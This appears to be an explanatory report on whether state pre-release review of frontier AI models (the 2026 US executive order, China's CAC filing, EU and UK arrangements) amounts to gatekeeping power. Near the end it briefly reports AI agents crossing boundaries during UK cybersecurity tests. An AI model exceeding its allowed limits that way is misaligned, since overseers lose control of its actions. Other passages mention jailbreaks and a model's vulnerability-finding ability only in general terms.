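# Government authority over access to new AI models: is state review a gatekeeping power?

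## How governments came to test AI models before release

In pre-release review, a government body examines a new AI model before the developer releases it. In the United States, the practice began in 2024, when a federal measurement institute signed testing agreements with two companies. Two years later, it involved the National Security Agency, a classified threshold and a framework that the White House declined to publish. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export rules against a model already on the market, and the developer withdrew it from all customers worldwide.

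The administration calls its review voluntary. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that it is voluntary "in name only". The think tank says the president now controls which powerful models reach the public, when, and who gets them early, although Congress never passed a law granting that control. They disagree over whether the government only examines models or in practice decides on their release.

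### Models, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly in the lead in the United States, where Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI do in China. Because these models are general-purpose, the same one that drafts a letter can repair a computer program or search it for a security hole. A government worried about hacking therefore has to examine a product that most customers buy for something else.

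Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Developers make models available in two main ways, and the difference matters throughout this subject.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on servers they control. Customers send questions to the model there and receive only its answers. Because customers never hold the weights, a developer can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 on the same day it received a government order.

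A developer can instead publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own machines, copy it, alter it and strip out its safeguards. Neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. A state that wants to keep an open-weight model from the public therefore has to act before publication, whereas it can act against a model on a company's servers at any time. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which is why rules about testing tend to come with rules about secure storage.

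Staged release is a middle option between keeping a model private and offering it to everyone. The developer gives the model to a small group first and to wider groups later. This gives the organisations in the early group, often called trusted partners, time to repair their own systems before attackers have the same tool. It also gives the developer time to improve the model's safeguards, which users can bypass with jailbreaks, requests worded to get an answer the safeguards should have blocked.

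### Promises, then reports

The first federal scheme was the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023, in which companies promised to "red-team" their major new models, meaning that testers would act as attackers and look for dangerous behaviour. The tests were to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, to guard unreleased weights against theft and disloyal staff, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

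The commitments applied only to a model more powerful overall than the company's own best existing one, regardless of what other developers had built. They called for outside experts to take part in testing, but they did not give any government agency access to a model before release or require a company to hold a model back if the tests went badly. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force.

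President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). It made testing before use federal policy and singled out one class of model, the "dual-use foundation model", for special attention. A model fell into this class if it had at least tens of billions of parameters, worked across many kinds of task, and performed very well (or could easily be modified to do so) at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples was a model that enabled powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards to prevent their misuse.

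Biden also invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. He used it to make companies that trained the largest models share certain safety test results with the government, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Unlike the 2023 promises, this requirement was legally binding, but companies did not need the government's agreement before releasing a model.

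President Trump ended the duty on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by rescinding the order through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The testing institute that survived

One part of Biden's system, the US AI Safety Institute, survived the repeal. His administration had set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which NIST was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

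The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated the agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

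Developers frequently give CAISI a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure its full capabilities without first having to get past the filters. Specialists from other agencies may take part through a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI sends its findings to the developers, who may improve the product if they choose.

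It is hard for outsiders to tell how much difference those evaluations made. NIST's announcement names none of the models tested and mentions no release that a test delayed. CAISI was also not a large or stable organization. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded compared with its counterparts abroad. In April the administration dismissed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after a few days and replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. According to Goldman, a more basic weakness is that much of the government's testing depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests.

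### Mythos and Project Glasswing

A single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, turned this modest programme into a White House priority. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. The company's reason, given in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

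One of the flaws was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and it let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model linked several weaknesses into a chain that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed the flaws in all three programs by the time of the announcement.

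A tool of this kind is equally useful to defenders and attackers, so Anthropic released it in stages under the name Project Glasswing. It gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, ten times the maximum Congress had approved in January for expanding CAISI, though credits at a company's own prices are not equivalent to cash.

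By 2 June 2026, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

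No law required any of this. Anthropic chose to withhold the model, chose the partners and set the security conditions they had to meet, while discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The next developer to reach the same level might choose differently, and the government had no rule for that case. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order to set out how such models should be evaluated before release. Goldman noted how close this came to the Biden policies that Trump's advisers had attacked.

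### The agencies and their powers

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It created a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified process. The four federal bodies that matter most in what followed have quite different powers.

CAISI tests models under its agreements with developers, but it cannot block a release. It is also the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

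The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director sets the threshold for which models the review is meant to cover, after consulting other officials. Developers can choose whether to take part.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs. It can issue directives about the security of civilian federal systems, and these bind agencies but not AI developers.

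The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. It can require a company to obtain a licence and can refuse to grant one. Of the four, only BIS can directly stop a developer from supplying a model to some of its customers. BIS has no part in the testing agreements, but its licensing power is close to a veto, and it belongs to the same department as CAISI, which has no veto of its own. Both answer to the Secretary of Commerce.

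Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that officials from across the administration, rather than from any one of these bodies, would take part in the review under the order, and that it would cover only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release.

### Main events after the Mythos announcement

- May 2026: Trump put off signing the executive order, which Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes.
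- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issued a memorandum on getting the most advanced models to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- 12 June 2026: the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was disabling both for every customer.
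- 26 June 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners only, at the government's request.
- 30 June 2026: the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for the two models, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
- 1 July 2026: Fable 5 was back online worldwide, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
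- 8 July 2026: news broke that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, a report that the Center for American Progress quotes.
- 3 August 2026: the White House said that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
- 4 August 2026: White House staff went through the framework with invited companies.
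- 27 August 2026: the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.
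- 6 October 2026: Anthropic announced a three-tier access programme for security professionals, which Project Glasswing's members would join.
- 13 October 2026: the framework was still unpublished, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

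## What makes a review a gatekeeping power

A review is a gatekeeping power if the state gets its way when it and the developer disagree about a model's release. Officials can have the ability to examine models or control over their release without having both. Neither the label "voluntary" nor the number of models tested shows whether they have that control.

A state has gatekeeping power over a model if it can in practice decide whether, when or to whom the developer releases it. Suppose an official would prefer that a developer not launch a model. The state has gatekeeping power if the developer would then have to delay the launch, drop some customers or cancel, but not if it could launch anyway and carry on in business much as before, however many tests the state has run. A state can have this power without a statute and without ever using it.

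Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor of government, describes gatekeeping power as one of three powers of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In an interview, Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), he distinguishes it from directive power (ordering companies to do things) and conceptual power (shaping the vocabulary and methods of a field). Gatekeeping power comes from the FDA's ability to veto a new drug, and much of its effect is hard to see. A company may abandon a promising compound halfway through its trials because it expects the FDA to reject it. In such a case the FDA has refused nothing, and the news rarely covers it. A regulator may therefore be powerful even if it has never refused a product.

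Henry Miller, a former FDA official, ties the idea more closely to law in *Drug Kingpin*, his review of Carpenter's book on the agency in Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that regulators have gatekeeping power when a company needs their approval before it can legally sell a product. Few federal agencies have this power. Besides the FDA, his examples are the Environmental Protection Agency, for pesticides, and an Agriculture Department service, for animal vaccines and genetically engineered plants.

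Miller's version is easier to apply, but it leaves out de facto licensing, where no law requires approval but developers still do not release models without it. The Center for American Progress alleges that this is happening in the United States, and a purely legal definition would rule out that claim by definition. The practical definition is harder to apply because it requires knowing what would happen to a developer that refused, and often no developer has.

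The sociology paper *The Impact of Status Differences on Gatekeeping* (Corra, 2014) defines gatekeepers as people who control access to benefits they do not own. A client has to reach a deal with the gatekeeper before it can deal with anyone on the other side. A simple model shows why this position is worth having. Two people of equal standing who must divide 29 points, and get nothing if they fail to agree, should each end up with 14.5. Now suppose one of them controls access to a second bargain, from which the other expects another 14.5. If the talks fail, the client loses that expected gain as well, which leaves it at −14.5 and the gatekeeper at 0.

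Corra predicts that the two settle where their resistance is equal. A person's resistance is the gap between the best possible payoff (here 28) and the actual one, divided by the gap between the actual payoff and the payoff if talks fail. With C for the client's share and G for the gatekeeper's:

(28 − C) / (C + 14.5) = (28 − G) / G, where C + G = 29

In a stylised bargain, the client gets 11.72 and the gatekeeper 17.28, which is 2.78 more than an even split. Those numbers do not carry over to governments, but the more a release is worth to a developer, the more the developer will probably concede to get it. The concession need not be money. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, expects an administration that can block a laboratory's revenue to ask for changes in what the model will say. Carpenter made a related point about the FDA, telling Pharmaceutical Executive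 that its gatekeeping power would decline as other countries' drug markets grew, because companies would depend less on the American market.

### Notification, testing, advice, preclearance, licensing and recall

Notification, testing and advice are milder arrangements that are easy to mistake for gatekeeping. Under a notification duty, the developer must tell the state about a model but can then release it. Biden's rule on sharing safety test results imposed such a duty. Testing, as under CAISI's agreements, gives officials access to the model itself, so they learn more, but the results are not binding. Officials with an advisory role can recommend a repair or a delay, but the developer decides whether to make it.

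Preclearance prohibits the release of a product until an authority agrees to it. Licensing is a standing requirement to hold a permit, which the authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. It can apply to a company or a data centre as well as to a single model. In a recall, the authority orders a product off the market after its release.

Preclearance and recall can both keep a model from the public, but only preclearance does so when officials do nothing. Recall is also of little use against an open-weight model. Against a model on the developer's own servers, it can be nearly as strong as a veto, because the developer knows the state can act on the day of the launch.

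Developers disagree about which of these they want. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies. Anthropic wants a new agency that could test frontier models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In 2023 Microsoft proposed a regulator that would license both the models and the data centres that train them. Google proposes an industry-funded, government-supervised body to which developers would certify their own models before a "significantly more capable" release. OpenAI would build up CAISI as the central tester but does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects pre-release review and would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

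Only Anthropic's and Microsoft's proposals clearly give the state gatekeeping power. Google's is harder to classify. It would require certification before release, but developers would do the certifying themselves, and Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google presents this as an alternative to a discretionary power to block releases. Whether the proposal creates a gatekeeping power would depend largely on whether the body could reject a certificate.

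### Control over release and control over use

A state can control whether a model is released, or it can leave the model on the market and control who may use it. The US order to cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted who could use the models, but it ended in a shutdown for everyone. Control over use can become control over release when a developer can't, or won't, separate permitted customers from the rest.

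In October 2026, Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreign customers reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model). So foreign customers could use a model whose weights the state wanted to keep in China.

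EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft's tests for large models include training that used 10²⁶ calculations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking. The draft does not specify which rankings count. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but a duty to register certain transfers, including licences for use overseas, took effect on 16 October.

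Within days, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Companies do not usually obtain rights merely by notifying someone, so if the account described the process correctly, this registration is already a form of permission.

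### Five questions to ask of any review

1. Must release wait? A developer may have to hold the model back until the review ends, or may be free to launch while officials are still testing.
2. Who makes the final decision? This means the person whose view prevails after the tests are in and the two sides still disagree.
3. What happens to a developer that declines? The cost may be a fine, a ban, a lost contract or nothing.
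4. Who chooses the early users? In a staged release, whoever draws up the first list decides which banks, hospitals and governments get a head start.
5. Can the decision be challenged? A developer might have a court, an appeal body or only another meeting with the same officials.

Whether the state has power over a model's release depends on whether the developer must wait for the review, who makes the decision, and whether the developer can decline to be reviewed. A state that chooses the early users has some of this power even if it never delays the general launch. A right to challenge the state's decisions does not remove the power, but it makes arbitrary use harder.

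### Three imaginary reviewers

A public testing body that cannot block anything can still have gatekeeping power over part of the market if every bank, hospital chain and ministry in the country refuses to buy a model without its certificate. A developer without the certificate can launch and sell to students and small firms, but the testers decide whether it can sell to the large customers. They have this power only because there is one certificate. Corra reports that gatekeepers must monopolise access to gain anything from it, and if the banks trusted a second tester equally, the developer could go there instead. A private tester in the same position would also have gatekeeping power, but the state would not, unless it had told the banks to require the certificate.

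A government that asked for 30 days with each new model would have no gatekeeping power if it did nothing to developers that refused, even if every developer agreed. They might agree because the government's testers are good and free of charge. But a developer that sells to the same government, or needs its licences to export, can seldom be sure that refusing will have no consequences, and that suspicion may be enough to make it wait. The US order of June 2026 also asks for 30 days, so whether it creates a gatekeeping power depends largely on what an American developer would lose by refusing.

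Finally, an official who has never refused a model still has a veto if developers must wait for approval and the review has no deadline. If developers can release without approval, the delay is only an annoyance. The veto is convenient for the official, who doesn't have to give reasons or issue a decision that developers could appeal. Even a review that does end could use up most or all of a developer's lead if it takes nine months and rivals are as close behind as Anthropic expected in June 2026. The usual remedy is a time limit after which a model counts as approved if the official hasn't responded.

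### China: a filing that works like a licence

China's system closely resembles the case of the official who never refuses, although its written rules describe something milder. Article 17 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. The article does not mention approval. Its filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave providers ten working days after launch to submit the details.

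What happens in practice is quite different, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The pseudonymous writer read the Chinese documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process. They described a second, tougher filing for public-facing models, which had grown up beside the old one:

- The company submits a report on its own safety tests, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
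- It opens accounts through which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can try the model before launch.
- If the CAC dislikes the answers, the company adjusts the model and the CAC tries again.

The technical standard for the assessment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, developers must show how they avoid 31 categories of risk, from discrimination to "violating core socialist values". Briefly also reports that local offices forward applications to the central CAC for final approval. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed were less sure how the work was divided. Some thought the provincial offices tested models themselves, while others thought they only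 passed on the paperwork.

Scholars have disagreed about whether China's process is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms now merely register their assessments and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that officials withheld acceptance of a filing until the model satisfied them, which made registration more like licensing. Bit Wise quotes both and concludes that Chinese regulators can keep a model offline if its content controls or safety do not satisfy them. That power matters more to a company waiting to launch than what the process is called.

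One of the lawyers said it isn't really possible to fail. A company that does not pass changes its model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. The state publishes only successful filings, so the totals are hard to interpret. In August 2024 the CAC counted 190. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* reports that the figure was 988 by 30 June 2026, with another 598 applications registered because they used a model that had already completed filing. A fivefold rise in under two years would be surprising if the regulator blocked most of the models it reviewed, but it does not show how long those companies waited or what they changed to pass.

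Refusing to take part is risky. Article 21 of the Chinese central government's Measures allows authorities to order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. Article 20 allows them to take technical measures against a non-compliant service from abroad. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content.

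China's review controls release to the public but leaves most research and industrial use alone. Under Article 2, the Measures don't apply to a company that builds a model and uses it without offering it to the public in mainland China. Officials narrowed the scope from an earlier draft after public consultation (Zou and Zhang, 2025, *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*). However, Bit Wise heard that some products meant only for businesses had also had to file.

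A developer dissatisfied with an assessment has little recourse. The Measures contain no procedure for contesting it, and a request to adjust the model and resubmit it is not a refusal that the developer could challenge in court. Zou and Zhang find a similar gap for users, who cannot appeal under the Measures when a provider cuts them off.

Loesel takes the Chinese registry as a warning to Washington that a light duty to register can become a veto. In China, a filing due after launch did become a test before launch, apparently without any change in the words of the law. But Chinese officials could also suspend a service that ignored them, so a scheme without any such penalty would have to change more to become a veto.

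### The European Union: no approval, but a power to withdraw

In the EU, a developer can put a general-purpose model on the market without prior approval. The testing and pre-market approval that Zou and Zhang describe in the EU's AI Act apply to particular high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and summarise their training data, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" have further duties to manage it.

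The state's power comes later. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties against any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92 if those do not suffice, with access that may extend to source code, and ask for measures under Article 93.

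The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes withdrawal as a measure for serious cases. The Commission can also accept a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk, make them binding and close the matter.

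The Commission can enforce such a request with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet would be more than €9 billion. A provider can contest the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, but few would choose to keep selling a model in the meantime.

The Commission has gatekeeping power over whether a model stays on the European market, but not over its first release. This difference matters most for open-weight models. The power also applies only within the EU, so a developer that finds the terms too hard can launch outside it instead.

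It is uncertain how readily the Commission will use this power. Its guidance for providers calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says that in one important way nothing changes in August. Christoph considers the AI Office badly short of staff and cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The CAC has also had trouble keeping up, according to one of Bit Wise's lawyers. In Europe, a staff shortage leaves models on the market that the office might have wanted to restrict, while in China it keeps companies waiting.

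### The United Kingdom: access by agreement

Britain comes closest to a government that asks to review models but takes no action against developers who refuse. Its AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. The institute's researchers look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards and help fix them. They inform the government and the developer, and the developer decides what to do.

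The government keeps details of the institute's testing and access private. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests or can access, for commercial and security reasons. This spares developers public embarrassment if they refuse access, which helps keep refusal easy. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has ever refused access or delayed a launch because of the institute's concerns.

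The arrangement may change. In August 2026, after AI agents had crossed boundaries during cybersecurity tests, Narayan defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). A law that only required developers to give the institute access would still let them decide whether to release a model. The review would become a gatekeeping power if developers also needed the institute's agreement before release.

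| | China (public generative AI services) | European Union (general-purpose models) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must release wait? | Yes in practice, until the CAC accepts the filing | No | No |
| Who makes the final decision? | The CAC | The developer at launch; the Commission afterwards | The developer |
| What happens to a developer that declines? | It risks suspension or removal of the service | It risks fines of up to 3% of turnover, and restriction or withdrawal of the model | No legal penalty |
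| Who chooses the early users? | The developer, but members of the public must wait for the filing | The developer | The developer |
| Can the decision be challenged? | The Measures contain no procedure, and there is seldom a formal refusal | Yes, in the EU courts | There is no decision to challenge |
| Gatekeeping power? | Yes, over release to the public | Only after release | No |

### Companies as gatekeepers

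Someone might object that frontier models had gatekeepers long before any state took an interest. Anthropic, for example, decided who would get Mythos. A hospital left out of Project Glasswing was no better off for having been excluded by a company rather than a ministry.

That is true for the hospital, but a company and a state are doing different things. Corra defines a gatekeeper as someone who controls access to something they do not own. Anthropic was declining to supply its own product. A state that blocks a release stops a willing seller from supplying willing buyers, and it can do this to every developer in the country at once.

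Competition also limits a company in a way that it does not limit a state. A customer refused by one developer can try another or download an open-weight model, but a developer refused by its own government cannot get permission from another government to sell at home. This difference shrinks when one company is far ahead. If Anthropic's forecast about its rivals was right, a bank that it refused in June had no better alternative for at least half a year. The difference would shrink further if the leading developers agreed on whom to admit, since Corra reports that several gatekeepers can profit together only if they organise a shared monopoly.

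A state can be more accountable than a company for refusing access to a model. A company that withholds its model usually does not have to give the people it turns away reasons or a hearing. A government can be required to give both, and the Commission's decisions can be challenged in court, but such accountability is not automatic, as China's filing system shows. Whether companies should have this power is a separate question from whether a state has it.

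The two kinds of gate can also merge. In China, app stores have to check that an AI service complies before they list it, according to Chambers. In November 2026 Apple added a page to its developer site where makers of chatbots, image generators and similar apps for mainland China submit their filing information. Developers must provide it when they apply to list a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 for existing ones, as TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports. Apple runs the store and collects proof of the filing, but only the CAC can accept the filing.

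## What the June 2026 executive order allows and forbids

Executive Order 14409 places no duty on any AI developer. It instructs federal officials, and many of its instructions concern the government's own defences. Section 2 tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can coordinate their search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Section 3 deals with the release of new models. Its three clauses address which models are covered, a voluntary scheme for examining them, and licensing.

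### The classified threshold

Clause 3(a) gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified measure of how good AI models are at hacking. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final say on the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although its testing centre, CAISI, has long experience of testing commercial models. The lead agencies consult Commerce, among others, only about section 3 as a whole.

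The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not meet it. Biden's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" also covered serious risks to public health.

The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. Clause 3(b)(i) lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model still under development qualifies, but does not name an office. A finding that a model is covered imposes no duty on its developer, who can choose whether to hand it over for testing.

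Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't tell in advance whether its next model will pass the threshold, though officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but points out that the government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

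### The 30-day window

Clause 3(b)(ii) lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". The word "other" makes the government the first trusted partner. Officials must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property, and guard against disloyal insiders.

The order envisages a release in stages, first to the government, then to trusted partners and later, usually, to everyone. The 30-day maximum covers only the government's stage. The law firm guide Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* gets this right and warns that the practical delay before open-market release can exceed 30 days. Many reports, including Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), instead describe the period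 as 30 days before public release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) makes the same mistake and also turns the maximum into a minimum, saying companies give the government access "at least 30 days" before the public.

The public's additional wait depends on the partners, because the order doesn't limit how long they can have a model before its public release. Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on 1 September and plans to give partners access on 1 October. If the partners then need six weeks to repair their systems, the public gets the model on 12 November, 72 days after the government did, without anyone exceeding the limit the order does set.

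The clause counts the 30 days back from a date the developer sets. It has no procedure for extending them and does not require anyone's approval when they end. Nothing in section 3 stops the developer from going ahead if officials are still unhappy on the last day.

### Choosing the trusted partners

Under clause 3(b)(iii), developers can "collaborate" with the government to select the partners that get early access. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The clause contains no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number and no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government.

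In April, Anthropic drew up the list for Project Glasswing itself. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access to such models by August, with no published eligibility rules. She considers the list potentially the most consequential feature of the process. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that the lists would need explicit government approval, although an official denied to the network that the government approves releases at all. Requiring approval of the lists would go well beyond the ordinary meaning of "collaborate".

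### What clause 3(c) does not do

Under clause 3(c), nothing in that section of the order "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory government licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

This clause is a rule about how to read section 3. An official could not cite section 3 as authority to make developers apply for permission, but the clause does not prohibit the official from using a power that comes from somewhere else. Similarly, if a landlord writes that "nothing in this letter gives you permission to keep a dog", a tenant whose lease already allows dogs can still keep one.

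Section 5(a)(i) explicitly preserves whatever authority the law already grants to an agency, so BIS could still require an export licence for an AI model if the statutes behind export controls allowed it. Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. This was hard to reconcile with the spirit of a voluntary scheme, but it did not contradict clause 3(c), because Commerce was not relying on section 3. The Center for American Progress disagrees and calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the clause.

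The clause also disclaims a power to require permits that section 3 could hardly have granted. The online law journal Just Security points out that the administration could lawfully have set up a permit system only under an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and the order invokes no such statute. It thinks the courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The clause is still of some use because it prevents officials from arguing that section 3 authorizes permits, and it puts the president's stated intention on record.

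But a developer cannot enforce that intention in court, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable rights against the United States or its officials. A company that believed an official was running a disguised licensing scheme would have to sue under some other law. Trump can also change the order by signing another, which is how he revoked Biden's.

### The May draft

Trump nearly signed a version with a longer review. He dropped it 12 days before signing the final text, reportedly because he feared that cumbersome regulation would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), an article on the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters.

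That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR finds only one other notable difference, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. If its comparison is complete, the licensing clause was already in the draft that Trump turned down.

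Shortening the window from 90 days to 30 was a real concession. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos within six to twelve months. A 90-day window would take up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a 30-day window would take up a twelfth to a sixth.

The pressure came from people in and around the administration as well as from companies. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI who by then worked outside the White House, secured the 30 days and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. He also got the order limited to advanced models. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. Axios relies on unnamed sources for all of this, so its account may reflect the version the winners preferred.

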